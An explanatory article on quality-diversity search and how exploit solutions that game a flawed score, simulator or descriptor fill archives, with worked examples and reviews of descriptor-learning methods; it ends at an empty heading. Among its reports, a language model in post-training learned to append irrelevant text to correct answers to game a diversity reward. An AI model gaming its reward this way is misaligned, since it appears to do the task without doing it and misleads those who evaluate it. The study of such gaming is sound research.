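# Quality-diversity archives and exploit solutions: finding them, excluding them and choosing around them

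## What a quality-diversity archive is and how an exploit gets into it

Quality-diversity (QD) algorithms are search methods that return many solutions to a problem, each good of its kind, whereas an ordinary optimiser returns a single best one. They come from evolutionary computation, a branch of computer science in which programs search for solutions by copying, varying and selecting candidates. *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues, 2020) lists several uses of QD algorithms, including designing gaits for six-legged robots, bodies for soft robots and images that fool neural networks.

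A quality-diversity (QD) algorithm stores its solutions in an archive, a table in which each cell represents a different kind of solution. Each cell holds the highest-scoring solution of its kind found so far, called its elite. The score is a proxy for what the designer wants, and a solution can sometimes score highly without delivering it. The archive may contain such bad solutions alongside usable ones, or it may fill up with bad solutions of every kind.

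### Sims's falling creatures

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures in a world with simulated physics. Each body was made of connected blocks, and a small neural network drove its joints. To evolve walking, Sims scored each creature on its average ground speed over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds, hoping for clever limbs or snake-like motion. The early runs produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, as Lehman, Clune and colleagues recount in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of first-hand anecdotes. Some somersaulted as they fell, which extended the motion.

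A uniform pole 1.8 metres tall that topples without sliding moves its centre of mass 0.9 metres sideways, which averages 9 centimetres a second over ten seconds. A pole twice as tall scores twice as much. A legged creature, by contrast, has to coordinate several joints before it can travel any distance. Sims closed the loophole by letting each body settle to its lowest stable position before measuring its speed. His page, *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, still links to a reel of "bloopers" with outtakes of this sort.

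In Sims's experiment, the *score* (called fitness in the evolutionary literature) was average ground speed. The *evaluator* is whatever produces the score, here the physics simulator and the code that measured speed in it. A creature that scores well by walking is an *intended solution*. A creature that scores well through a flaw in the score or the evaluator, without doing what the designer wanted, is an *exploit*. A score of 9 doesn't show which of the two a creature is, because the distinction depends on what Sims meant by walking.

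### Three ways in

The falling creatures exploited a flaw in the scoring formula, which rewarded speed from any cause. The simulated physics was sound, since a real tower would topple too. Such formulas can be hard to fix. Krcah, who built on Sims's work with a different simulator, tried to breed jumpers and first scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, and occasionally a tall static tower that scored well without moving. He then scored them on the height reached by whichever block had started lowest. Some creatures now appeared to jump nearly ten times better. When Krcah watched them, he saw long poles with a heavy head that kicked off, fell head first and swung the foot up behind them.

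Sims's swimmers exploited a flaw in the evaluator instead. Speed through water was a reasonable objective, but the simulator gave them speeds that no real body would have had. It at first computed motion with Euler integration, a crude numerical method whose errors accumulated when parts moved fast. Creatures that twitched small body parts gained energy from those errors and moved quickly through the water. Some of his jumpers knocked two of their own corners together, which triggered a bug in the collision code and threw them into the air.

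Imagining each creature in a perfect simulator separates the cases. The tower would still fall and still score, so the designer has to rewrite the score. The designer has to fix the physics for the twitching swimmer, because it would lose its advantage in a perfect simulator. Lehman and colleagues sort their anecdotes in much the same way, into "misspecified fitness functions" and "unintended debugging", though some cases don't fit neatly. GenProg, an evolutionary program that repairs buggy software, once produced a candidate that deleted the files holding the correct answers. The test code then gave perfect scores to that candidate and all its peers. Lehman and colleagues class this as a misspecified fitness function, but one could equally call it a broken evaluator.

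Noise also lets bad elites into the archive, even without such a flaw. If a solution's score varies between trials, an algorithm that evaluates it only once may store it because of a lucky score, as *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (2022) points out. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (2023) warns that such lucky solutions can end up making up most of an archive. A lucky elite is not strictly an exploit, because its score will probably drop if it is evaluated again, whereas Sims's tower falls over every time.

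### The MAP-Elites algorithm

MAP-Elites, short for Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites, is one of the simplest and most widely used QD algorithms. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) gave the first detailed description. Before the search starts, the user chooses a score, f(x), for a candidate x, and a descriptor, b(x), which is a short list of measured features such as height and weight. Each feature becomes one axis of the archive, and dividing each axis into intervals produces the cells. The algorithm then runs as follows.

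1. Generate a batch of random candidates, evaluate them and put each in its cell, keeping only the best where several fall in the same one.
2. Pick a filled cell at random and copy its elite.
3. Mutate the copy, that is, change it at random. (Some versions also cross it with a second elite.)
4. Evaluate the new candidate. The evaluator returns its score and its descriptor together.
5. Look up the cell that matches the descriptor.
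6. If the cell is empty, store the candidate. If the cell has an occupant, replace it only when the new score is higher, and discard the loser.
7. Go back to step 2 until the budget of evaluations runs out.

Mathematically, the aim is to find, for every descriptor value b, the candidate x that maximises f(x) subject to b(x) = b. Nobody can solve these problems one by one in advance, because a candidate's descriptor is unknown until the evaluator has run. Some cells may stay empty for good, either because physical law rules out a robot of a certain height and weight or because the search fails to find one.

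MAP-Elites chooses parents from the filled cells with equal probability, so a very high score doesn't give a solution extra offspring. In a conventional evolutionary algorithm, a high-scoring exploit has more offspring than its rivals and can soon take over the population. Its descendants in MAP-Elites have to win the archive one cell at a time, though they may well do so. When Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of elites in a neural-network task, they found that most came from parents in nearby cells. If the same holds for exploits, an exploit's descendants will most likely take the neighbouring cells next.

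### Six candidates and four cells

The example below uses invented candidates, listed in the order they arrive, to show each outcome of the replacement rule. The score is Sims's original one, average ground speed over ten seconds. Height (under or over one metre) and mass (under or over 1.5 kilograms) divide the creatures into four cells.

| Candidate | Origin | Behaviour | Cell | Score (cm/s) | Outcome |
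|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | random | shuffles | short, light | 3 | fills empty cell |
| B | random | hops on one leg | tall, light | 4 | fills empty cell |
| C | random | crawls | short, heavy | 5 | fills empty cell |
| D | mutant of A | shuffles more slowly | short, light | 2 | discarded |
| E | mutant of B | stiff 1.8-metre pole, falls over | tall, light | 9 | replaces B |
| F | mutant of C | walks stiffly | tall, heavy | 3 | fills empty cell |

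The archive now holds A, C, E and F, of which E is the exploit. A search for the single fastest creature would return only E, while the archive still has three creatures that move under their own power. But the hopper B is gone, and the algorithm keeps no record of it. Even a much better hopper, at 8 centimetres a second, would fail to enter B's old cell.

E is also a parent now, like any other elite. Suppose one of its mutants is a heavy pole 1.6 metres tall. It scores 8 and replaces F in the tall, heavy cell. Another mutant, light and 0.9 metres tall, scores 4.5 and replaces A in the short, light cell. The crawler C keeps its cell only because a pole under one metre cannot score 5 just by toppling. After eight evaluations, only one of the four cells holds an intended solution.

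### Where the method came from

QD algorithms grew out of an attempt to search without a score. In *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008), Lehman and Stanley argued that a score can keep a search from reaching the goal it measures. In the standard example, a robot in a maze is scored on its straight-line distance to the exit. A robot that drives into a dead end beside the exit scores well, so the search gets stuck there. Lehman and Stanley wrote in the longer journal version, *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), that objective functions may "actively misdirect" search.

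Their remedy, novelty search, rewards a candidate only for behaving differently from what has come before. The novelty of x is its average distance to its k nearest neighbours among the current population and a store of past candidates:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ), summed over the k nearest neighbours μᵢ.

Exploits pose a somewhat different problem from the one novelty search addressed. In the maze, a robot that reaches the exit still gets the highest score, but the search gets stuck at lower scores. In Sims's world, the wrong creature got the highest score. Diversity helps a search get unstuck, but that doesn't mean it helps when the highest-scoring solution is the wrong one.

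Rewarding only novelty in body shape has a weakness, because most strange bodies do not move. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Evolving a Diversity of Creatures through Novelty Search and Local Competition*, therefore added a second reward based on how many of a creature's 15 nearest neighbours in body shape travelled less far than it did. A tall, light creature thus competed only with creatures of similar build. They tested this on a modern re-implementation of Sims's system, measuring body shape by height, mass and number of active joints. They compared four set-ups over 15 runs each: selection for distance alone, novelty alone, novelty with competition against everyone, and novelty with local competition.

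Competition against everyone produced the creatures that travelled furthest, but its runs generally converged on one body plan. Local competition covered the range of bodies about as widely as novelty alone, and was best at finding good performers in each region of that range. A typical run kept a one-legged hopper, a crab-like creature and two different quadrupeds together. Its best creature was not statistically better than the best from selection for distance alone. Lehman and Stanley thought the diversity was worth the loss in distance. One of their reasons, which comes close to a claim about exploits, is that the overall winner may owe its place to an accident of the physics engine, since one engine may favour four legs and another a worm.

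MAP-Elites kept local competition but otherwise greatly simplified the algorithm. It replaced nearest neighbours with fixed cells and used the archive itself as the breeding population. Mouret and Clune promised variety along whichever axes the user cares about, a map of how those features affect the score, and often a better best solution than a conventional optimiser finds. Their evidence was preliminary, and they planned to redo the experiments in their draft. On the neural-network task, MAP-Elites beat three other methods on every measure they used. On simulated soft robots, it filled far more of the archive, but its single best robot was not significantly better, and the conventional methods came closer to the best known result in the cells they filled.

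### Coverage and QD-score

Researchers usually judge an archive by two numbers. Coverage is the share of its cells that hold a solution; Mouret and Clune count only the cells that it is possible to fill. The QD-score adds up the scores of all the elites:

QD-score = Σ f(xᵢ), summed over the filled cells i.

Pugh and colleagues introduced this sum in 2015, in the conference paper that also coined the term "quality diversity", and *Quality Diversity* (2016) expanded on that work with experiments in larger mazes. The sum can be an objective as well as a measure, and *Differentiable Quality Diversity* defines the whole QD problem as maximising it.

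Exploits can raise both coverage and the QD-score. An exploit that lands in an empty cell raises coverage by one cell and the QD-score by its full score (assuming scores are positive). An exploit that displaces an intended solution doesn't change coverage, but raises the QD-score by the difference between their scores. In the worked example, an archive of A, B, C and F has full coverage and a QD-score of 3 + 4 + 5 + 3 = 15. Once E has replaced B, the QD-score is 20. After the two further poles, it is 26.5. Coverage is still full, but the number of cells held by intended solutions has dropped from four to one.

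A designer watching the recorded coverage and QD-score during the run would also see no warning that exploits were entering the archive. In the default algorithm, a filled cell never empties and its solution is replaced only by one with a higher score, so neither metric can fall.

### Two hopes

One hope is that an archive exposes exploits by laying them out on a map where a person can see them. This happened when Mouret and Clune evolved soft robots. They sorted the robots by how much of the available space the body filled and how much of the body was stiff, bone-like material, and scored the distance covered in ten simulated seconds. The map showed a long, thin island of high scores where bodies filled roughly 7% of the space. The robots there were all vertical sheets one block thick, and "some quirk of the simulator" let them outperform thicker bodies. The island was visible at a glance,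 while Mouret and Clune guessed that a traditional optimiser might need hundreds or thousands of runs to reveal it. It stood out because the cells around it scored lower, so a quirk that favoured bodies of every thickness would not have produced a visible island.

The other hope is that the archive supplies alternatives. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues observe that a simple formula seldom captures a real engineering problem, so engineers run the optimiser, dislike the result, adjust the formula and run it again. A QD algorithm instead gives them many solutions, typically a few thousand, and they can choose among these using knowledge that was left out of the score, such as how easy a part is to manufacture. Roboticists already use archives as a reserve of other gaits for damaged robots. A designer who finds that the top-scoring elite is an exploit might likewise choose a different one, provided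 that an intended solution, such as the crawler in the worked example, is still in the archive.

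## Choosing axes of diversity that separate exploits from intended solutions

An archive holds a usable alternative to an exploit only if that alternative scores highest in its cell. The designer's choice of descriptor largely determines whether this happens, because the descriptor decides which solutions compete with each other. Well-chosen axes place exploits in different cells from the solutions the designer wants, but if the axes are chosen poorly, one exploit can win every cell.

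### The survival condition

The condition below follows in a few lines from the replacement rule of MAP-Elites, which *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) still gives in its original form. The condition itself does not come from a published paper.

As before, f(x) is the score of a solution x and b(x) its descriptor. Solutions compete for a cell c if their descriptors fall inside it. Leaving aside solutions that simply perform badly, each competitor is either an intended solution or an exploit. Two numbers then describe the contest:

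I(c) = the highest f(x) among intended solutions with b(x) in c

E(c) = the highest f(x) among exploits with b(x) in c

If no exploit can reach the cell, E(c) is minus infinity. If the search is perfect, meaning that it finds the best competitor for every cell, and each cell holds one solution, an intended solution ends up in cell c exactly when

I(c) > E(c).

In a tie, whichever solution arrived first keeps the cell.

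Only the best exploit in each cell matters. If it outscores every intended solution in the cell, the archive keeps none of them, even one that scored almost as high. Exploits that score below the best intended solution do no harm, however many there are. If the highest-scoring solution overall is an exploit, no choice of axes can keep it out of the archive, because it wins whichever cell it lands in. The axes can at most confine it to that cell.

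A search tries only a fraction of the possible candidates, and an intended solution keeps its cell until the search finds a higher-scoring exploit there. Running the search for longer can therefore make the archive worse. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues give 20 million evaluations as a typical budget for finding about 15,000 gaits for a six-legged robot. That is more than a thousand evaluations for every gait kept, which gives the search many chances to find an exploit.

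### A walking robot and a simulator glitch

Suppose a designer scores simulated four-legged robots on their speed in centimetres per second and sorts them into five cells along one axis, the share of time their feet spend on the ground. The simulator has a bug that makes a foot pressed hard into the floor spring back with more energy than went in, which throws the robot forward. The numbers in this example are invented.

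In the mildest case, the glitch works only when the robot spends nearly all its time in the air, so solutions that use it occupy one cell. In a worse case, the robot can trigger the glitch with one foot while dragging the others, so these solutions occupy all five cells. The designer then adds a second axis, the largest force on any foot, and splits it at five times the robot's weight. The intended gaits produce forces below three times the robot's weight, and the glitch always produces a force above twenty times.

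| Time feet spend on the ground | Best intended gait | Elite if the glitch reaches one cell | Elite if the glitch reaches all five | Force axis added: low-force elite | Force axis added: high-force elite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | hop, 22 | glitch, 60 | glitch, 60 | hop, 22 | glitch, 60 |
| 20–40% | bound, 30 | bound, 30 | glitch, 55 | bound, 30 | glitch, 55 |
| 40–60% | trot, 34 | trot, 34 | glitch, 50 | trot, 34 | glitch, 50 |
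| 60–80% | walk, 25 | walk, 25 | glitch, 40 | walk, 25 | glitch, 40 |
| 80–100% | shuffle, 12 | shuffle, 12 | glitch, 28 | shuffle, 12 | glitch, 28 |
| Cells held by intended gaits | | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

If the glitch is confined to one cell, the designer loses the hop but keeps the other four gaits. If it takes over all five, the archive has full coverage but contains nothing usable. The glitch replaces a gait only if it is faster, so if it had moved at only 10 centimetres a second in the last row, the shuffle would have stayed in the archive.

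The force axis brings back all five gaits, even though the bug remains and the glitch is as fast as before, because gaits and glitches no longer compete for the same archive cells. The QD-score again doesn't reveal the loss of gaits, since it rises from 161 with four gaits in the archive to 233 with none. It reaches 356 with five gaits and five glitches.

The force axis protects the real gaits only if every version of the glitch lands on the high-force side. Suppose the search finds a gentler version whose force peaks at four times the robot's weight and which moves at 26 centimetres a second. It lands on the low-force side, where it can replace the hop, the walk and the shuffle if it can reach their cells. The bound and the trot are fast enough to keep theirs. The replacement rule favours these gentler versions because it keeps any mutant that falls below the force threshold and is faster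 than the gait in its cell.

### Axes that follow the score

QD researchers already classify axes by how they relate to the score. In *Quality Diversity* (Frontiers in Robotics and AI, 2016), Pugh, Soros and Stanley called an axis aligned if it tends to correlate with the score. A maze robot's final position is aligned because it shows how near the robot came to the exit. The direction the robot faced at successive stages of its run is unaligned, because a robot can face north most of the time and either escape or get stuck.

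Pugh, Soros and Stanley were concerned with whether the search would find good solutions at all. A search that uses only an unaligned axis may fail to solve a hard maze, so they ran searches that used more than one description of behaviour at once, which overcame some of the difficulty. A designer can thus keep an unaligned axis for variety and add an aligned one to help the search find good solutions.

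An axis aligned with the score offers little protection against exploits. In the extreme case, the designer sorts the walking robots by speed and also scores them on it. The trot at 34 centimetres a second then no longer competes with the glitch at 60, but it does compete with everything between 30 and 40, including a slowed-down glitch at 39. The exploit's lead can be no larger than the width of a cell, but any lead is enough for it to replace the trot.

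The designer needs an axis aligned with the difference between exploits and intended solutions. Such an axis will usually correlate with the score too, as foot force does in the example, because the exploits are faster. But correlation with the score isn't enough, since speed correlates with it perfectly and fails to separate exploits from intended solutions. An aligned axis may even speed up the discovery of exploits by drawing the search towards high scores however they are achieved.

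### How a solution works and where it ends up

A descriptor can record an outcome, such as a robot's final position in a maze, or a mechanism, such as the percentage of time each of its feet touches the ground. *Quality with Just Enough Diversity in Evolutionary Policy Search* (2024) gives both of these standard examples.

Outcome axes suit a designer who wants a repertoire, such as one gait for every point a robot might need to reach, but they don't record how each outcome was reached. *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (2021) includes a simulated air-hockey task in which a robot arm pushes a puck. A plot of all the puck paths ending in one small square of the table shows that the pucks set off at different angles and took different routes. An archive sorted by final position would treat these paths as one kind of solution and keep only the highest-scoring.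 If one route passed through a wall because of a bug, it could displace the legitimate routes. A bug that could send the puck anywhere might displace the legitimate routes to every square.

Mechanism axes can separate such cases if the designer chooses the right quantity to measure. Sims's falling towers gained their speed by lowering their centre of mass, so an axis recording how far the centre of mass dropped would probably have separated them from walkers. An axis comparing the energy a creature gained with the energy its joints supplied might have identified his twitching swimmers. Body volume happened to separate the exploits among Mouret and Clune's soft robots, because the simulator's quirk favoured only very thin sheets.

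All of these axes are easiest to name after somebody has seen the exploit. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues call defining the descriptor a "challenging and crucial" part of the method and say it often takes prior knowledge of the task. Broad physical checks on force and energy may catch some unknown glitches, but a solution can exploit a flaw in the scoring formula without breaking any physical law.

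Designers who lack this prior knowledge can learn the axes from data. AURORA, the system in the air-hockey experiment, records the paths of objects and trains an autoencoder on them. This neural network compresses each path to a few numbers and then reconstructs the path from them. The compressed numbers serve as the descriptor, and AURORA retrains the network as the archive grows. Since the full path contains more information than the final position, the learned axes can capture differences that a hand-written outcome axis misses.

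Learned axes may still miss the difference between exploits and intended solutions. An autoencoder keeps whatever helps it reconstruct the recordings, and a large, harmless variation in route may affect reconstruction error more than a brief, impossible jump. If exploits have already filled much of the archive, retraining will also fit the axes to them and spread them over more cells. A designer can instead learn axes from people's judgments of which solutions are alike, so the axes at least reflect what people see as different.

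### Finer grids and fuller cells

Dividing an axis into narrower intervals can preserve an intended solution that shares a cell with an exploit. Suppose the trot keeps its feet on the ground 55% of the time, while the glitch works only between 40% and 50%. Splitting the 40–60% cell at 50% would give the trot its own cell. If the glitch also works at 55%, narrower intervals won't separate the two.

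Adding an axis also divides each old cell into smaller ones. In a perfect search, neither change can reduce the number of cells held by intended solutions, because an intended solution that beat every exploit in the old cell still beats those in its smaller cell. But the share of the archive held by intended solutions can fall. If the designer divides an intended solution's cell into four, that solution keeps one of them, but exploits may win the other three.

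The practical drawback of adding axes is the number of cells, which is the product of the number of intervals on each axis. Five axes with ten intervals each make 100,000 cells, and the search has to spread its evaluations over them. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues calculate that a 50-feature descriptor with only two intervals per feature would need over 10¹⁵ cells and about four petabytes of memory for the empty table. They also warn that noise can put a solution in the wrong cell, and narrower cells make this more likely.

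CVT-MAP-Elites, a variant by Vassiliades and colleagues, divides the descriptor space into a fixed number of regions, so the number doesn't grow as axes are added. In a search for 10,000 gaits for a six-legged robot, it performed equally well with 12, 24 and 36 features. But each added axis makes the regions coarser. A thousand regions amount to about 32 intervals per axis in two dimensions, ten in three and about three in six. An irrelevant axis can therefore lower the resolution of a useful one and put exploits back in the same region as intended solutions.

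Another option is to keep the k highest-scoring solutions in each cell. An intended solution then survives only while fewer than k exploits in its cell outscore it. This helps against a rare exploit, but less against one that easily mutates into variants that also score well, because those variants can fill all k places. The designer could require the k solutions to differ from one another, but would then need another measure of difference, which amounts to another axis.

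Deep-Grid MAP-Elites, which Flageat and Cully designed for noisy problems, doesn't require a new solution to outscore the one already in its cell. As Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues describe it, each cell holds up to, say, 50 solutions, and a new solution replaces one of them at random. A slow gait that doesn't exploit a glitch can therefore enter a cell full of gaits that do, but it won't necessarily stay there. In a full cell of 50, each arrival has a 1 in 50 chance of replacing it, so it has only about a 13% chance of surviving 100 arrivals. The algorithm also prefers high-scoring members of a cell as parents, so the gaits that exploit glitches will have more offspring.

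### Solutions that fool the descriptor

This section has assumed so far that the descriptor is measured correctly. But the evaluator produces the descriptor as well as the score, and a solution can exploit a flaw in either. Let t(x) be the feature the designer wants to measure and b(x) the actual measurement. A solution x games the descriptor when b(x) falls in cell c but t(x) does not. In a well-known case, a six-legged robot registered zero foot contact by walking on its elbows.

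A solution that fools the descriptor doesn't need a high score to enter an empty cell. Fooling the descriptor therefore works best where intended solutions are rare or impossible, such as at the ends of an axis. Each empty cell filled this way raises coverage, so the archive appears more diverse than it is.

The risk grows when a learned model measures the axes. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) built archives of short texts and used a language model to judge both their quality and their kind. To place an opinion piece on a sentiment axis, for example, the system asked the model whether the text was positive or negative and used the model's probabilities for the two answers. Equal changes in this measure did not match equal changes in the text, so the researchers made the cells narrower towards the ends of the axis.

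Uneven cells correct a distorted scale, but they cannot separate horror stories from texts that merely contain enough horror vocabulary to register as horror. Human readers can make that distinction. In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, annotators rated selected elites and assigned their own categories, and the researchers computed a second QD-score from those labels. A story that the model mistakenly placed in a new category would add nothing to this second score unless the annotator placed it there too. The study found reasonable agreement between the human and machine judgments. It also found that pre-trained surrogate models, an alternative way to automate such judgments, were more prone to reward hacking (exploiting a flawed score) on text.

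The clearest documented gaming of a diversity measure comes from language model training, where there is no archive. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for giving good answers that differed from each other. In one test, the model had to recommend a city to visit. When they measured diversity by the average distance between pairs of answers, two cities dominated the 100 sampled answers, because the average can be high with only two distinct answers. If four answers are split evenly between two distant cities, four of the six pairs are far apart, so the average distance is two thirds of the maximum.

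Chen and colleagues replaced the average with a determinant. A separate model turns each answer into a vector, and the determinant measures the volume that the vectors span. For two answers with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s². Any exact repetition makes it zero, however different the other answers are. This version produced a much wider choice of cities. On reasoning problems, though, when the reward depended only on the final result, the model learned to give the correct answer and then add irrelevant text, which made its responses look diverse. A fix based on similarity was also exploitable, so for these problems the researchers switched to a reward model, a trained network that scores the response. If an archive used the same sort of measurement as its descriptor, one correct answer with a hundred irrelevant endings could fill many cells at full score.

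### Sorting programs by the shape of their code

Axes can also describe a program's text rather than its behavior. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra, 2026) uses an archive of this kind. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. The paper's system, LIMEN, has a language model write both the code that determines what the agent observes and the code that computes the reward, together called an interface. It then trains agents on the interface and scores it by how often they complete the task.

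One axis of the archive is the number of values in the observation, grouped into ranges such as 1–50 and 51–100. The other is the size of the reward code, counted in nodes of its syntax tree (the program broken down into its elementary parts). Each search tried 30 interfaces, which typically filled 15 to 20 cells. Jaswal and colleagues credit the archive with keeping the search from repeatedly refining a single design.

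They tested LIMEN on three grid-world puzzles and two simulated robots, and retrained the best interface for each task with ten random seeds. Success rates were 99%, 99% and 85% on the easy, medium and hard puzzles, 48% for a four-legged robot recovering from pushes, and 45% for an arm following a moving target. Searching over the reward alone succeeded 19% of the time on the medium puzzle and 1% on the hard one, but beat the joint search on the arm, 70% to 45%. Their later analysis gives different figures for the reward-only searches, 2%, 4% and 71%. Searching over observations alone reached 100% on the easy puzzle and failed completely on the arm.

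The search clearly helped. Thirty interfaces sampled independently from the language model averaged 2.1% on the medium puzzle and 0.8% on the hard one, and the best of them scored far below the evolved interface. The search was less reliable on the hard puzzle, where two of five repeated searches reached 76% and 69% and the other three stalled below 10%. These comparisons don't show how much the two axes contributed, because the independent samples also lacked selection and feedback, and no experiment swapped the axes for others.

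The axes are a weak defence against exploits. Padding an observation with constants, or adding reward terms that cancel out, moves an interface to a new cell with little effect on what the agent learns. An exploit could therefore spread across the archive, as the glitch that reached all five cells did. Interfaces that work in different ways can also share a cell. The best interface for the arm has 94 observation values, including predictions of the target's future position computed from the simulator's own description of its path. A physical robot would often lack that information, as Jaswal and colleagues acknowledge about simulator data in general. An interface that relied on ordinary sensors could have the same number of values, and would lose the cell if it scored lower.

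LIMEN limits exploits through its score, which measures task success rather than the reward that the language model wrote. An interface whose agents collect reward without doing the task therefore scores badly. Jaswal and colleagues name their reliance on a trustworthy measure of success as a limitation. If that measure were flawed, a designer would need axes based on the trained agents' behaviour, such as how much force the robot's feet exert. The code axes have the advantage of giving the same value every time and requiring no training, whereas an agent's behaviour can vary between random seeds and move the interface to a different cell.

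## Learning the axes from human judgments of similarity

A person may see that two robots move differently but be unable to define a measurement that captures the difference. Defining one that will separate exploits nobody has seen yet is even harder. Researchers can instead ask people which solutions look alike and compute the axes from their answers.

Two groups published this idea eight days apart in October 2023. *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced QDHF, and *Diversity from Human Feedback* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2023) introduced DivHF. In both methods, people judge only how similar solutions are, and a formula or model still scores how good each one is.

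### From comparisons to axes

QDHF builds its axes during the search, as follows.

1. Evaluate some solutions and record a list of features for each. For a robot arm these were 20 numbers computed from the joint angles, and for images they were 512 numbers from a neural network.
2. Show a judge three solutions and ask whether the second or the third is more like the first.
3. Multiply each feature list by a matrix of adjustable weights, which reduces it to two coordinates. Adjust the weights until the distances between solutions agree with the judge's answers. The resulting map from solutions to coordinates is called an embedding.
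4. Use the two coordinates as the archive's axes and run MAP-Elites.
5. Pause, ask for judgments on solutions from the current archive, adjust the weights again, re-sort the solutions under the new axes and continue.

The first judgments concern random solutions, most of them poor, and axes that distinguish poor solutions from each other may not distinguish good ones. Ding and colleagues therefore adjust the weights at the start and after 10%, 25% and 50% of the search, using a quarter of the judgments each time.

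The adjustment in step 3 minimises a triplet loss. Suppose the judge says that x₁ is more like x₂ than x₃, and let z₁, z₂ and z₃ be their coordinates. The loss is

L = max(0, m + D(z₁, z₂) − D(z₁, z₃)),

where D is distance and m is a margin that the designer fixes. The loss is zero once x₃ is further from x₁ than x₂ is, by at least m.

For the walking robots in the previous section, let x₁ be the trot, x₂ the bound and x₃ the glitch that throws the robot forward, and suppose the judge finds the bound more like the trot than the glitch is. If their coordinates are (0, 0), (0.3, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.8), the bound is 0.5 from the trot and the glitch is 1.0 from it. With m = 1, the loss is 1 + 0.5 − 1.0 = 0.5, because the distances are in the right order but differ by only half the margin. If new weights move only the glitch, to (0.9, 1.2), its distance from the trot becomes 1.5 and the loss falls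 to zero. If the judge had instead found the glitch more like the trot, the original loss would have been 1 + 1.0 − 0.5 = 1.5, and training would have pulled the glitch and the trot together.

DivHF asks a slightly fuller question: which two of the three solutions are most alike, and which two differ most? If the answers are the pairs (1, 2) and (1, 3), with similarities s₁₂ and s₁₃ under the current embedding, the model's probability for the judge's ordering is

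P = exp(λs₁₂) / (exp(λs₁₂) + exp(λs₁₃)),

and the loss is −log P. The constant λ sets how sharply the probability responds to a difference in similarity. For λ = 1 and similarities of 0.8 and 0.3, P is about 0.62 and the loss about 0.47. This loss never quite reaches zero, so even a triple that the embedding already orders correctly continues to influence the weights. DivHF also collects all its judgments before the search starts.

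### How close the learned axes come to the right ones

To check whether the method recovers useful axes, Ding and colleagues tested it on two tasks whose true axes they already knew. In the first, an arm with ten joints had to reach every accessible point on a plane, and the score favoured equal joint angles. In the second, a small neural network drove a robot around a maze. The true axes were the final position of the arm's tip in the first task and of the robot in the second. A program generated the similarity judgments from those positions, 1,000 for the arm and 200 for the maze.

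They compared QDHF with a version that collected all its judgments at the start, with four variants of AURORA, which learns axes without judges, and with MAP-Elites on the true axes. The table gives QD-scores on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged over 20 runs for the arm and 10 for the maze. For each score, they re-sorted the solutions by the true axes. "All found" covers every solution the search discovered, and "final archive" covers only those it still held at the end.

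| Method | Arm, all found | Arm, final archive | Maze, all found | Maze, final archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QDHF | 72.5 | 56.4 | 42.0 | 22.5 |
| All judgments at the start | 54.5 | 31.8 | 35.6 | 23.7 |
| Best AURORA variant in each column | 53.0 | 18.3 | 40.0 | 22.9 |
| True axes | 74.8 | 74.8 | 42.7 | 42.7 |

Ding and colleagues emphasise that QDHF nearly matches the true axes when every solution found during the search is counted. The final archive matters more to a designer who needs alternatives to an exploit, and there QDHF falls well short of the true axes. In the maze, its final archive does no better than those of its rivals. The maze search reached 51.3% of the true cells, but the final archive covered only 27.2%. Many robots that finished in different places must have shared a cell under the learned axes at some point, and the archive kept only the highest-scoring one. It could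 discard an intended solution that shared a cell with a higher-scoring exploit in the same way.

Errors by the judge make this worse. When Ding and colleagues reversed a random 5% of the arm judgments, the final archive's QD-score barely changed, at 55.6. It fell to 44.5 with 10% reversed and to 35.4 with 20% reversed. Random reversals are a fairly mild test, since people who all overlook the same thing make the same error every time.

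Wang and colleagues tested DivHF on four simulated walking robots, again with a program as judge. The true axes were the fractions of time that each foot touched the ground. After training on 25,000 triples, the embedding ordered the three pairs in a new triple correctly 31% to 72% of the time, depending on the robot. Guessing would be right one time in six. An autoencoder trained on the same recordings without any judgments scored 17% to 37%, and their re-implementation of QDHF's loss scored 31% to 61%.

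Better agreement with the judge did not always produce a better archive. On the two-legged HalfCheetah robot, a simpler variant of DivHF ordered 35% of triples correctly, compared with 56% for the full version, but its QD-score was 60% higher. On average, the true axes gave QD-scores about two and a half times those of DivHF. Wang and colleagues also list the number of judgments needed as a limitation. At ten seconds an answer, 25,000 triples would take about 69 hours. A designer might prefer to spend that time choosing among finished elites.

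AURORA avoids that problem. Each time it retrains its autoencoder, it recomputes every solution's descriptor (*Relevance-guided Unsupervised Discovery of Abilities with Quality-Diversity Algorithms*, 2022). It then empties the archive, adds the solutions back and adjusts the minimum distance between them, raising it if the archive is larger than its target size and lowering it if the archive is smaller (*Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity in Unstructured and Unbounded Spaces*, 2025).

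AURORA's results vary with the task. It performed much worse than QDHF on the arm, but *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (2022) found only a very small loss of performance when AURORA replaced hand-chosen axes. Those experiments included adaptation tasks, such as coping with a damaged leg, where a repertoire can succeed with one suitable gait even if its axes differ from those a person would choose.

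Learned descriptors may also vary between runs of the same controller. *AutoQD* (2025), which also finds axes without human input, examined this by encoding repeated runs of up to 100 controllers from each of several archives. Its own descriptors varied little, so a few runs were enough to place a controller. The axes are therefore repeatable, but an exploit that behaves consistently will also land in the same cell each time.

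### Models in place of judges

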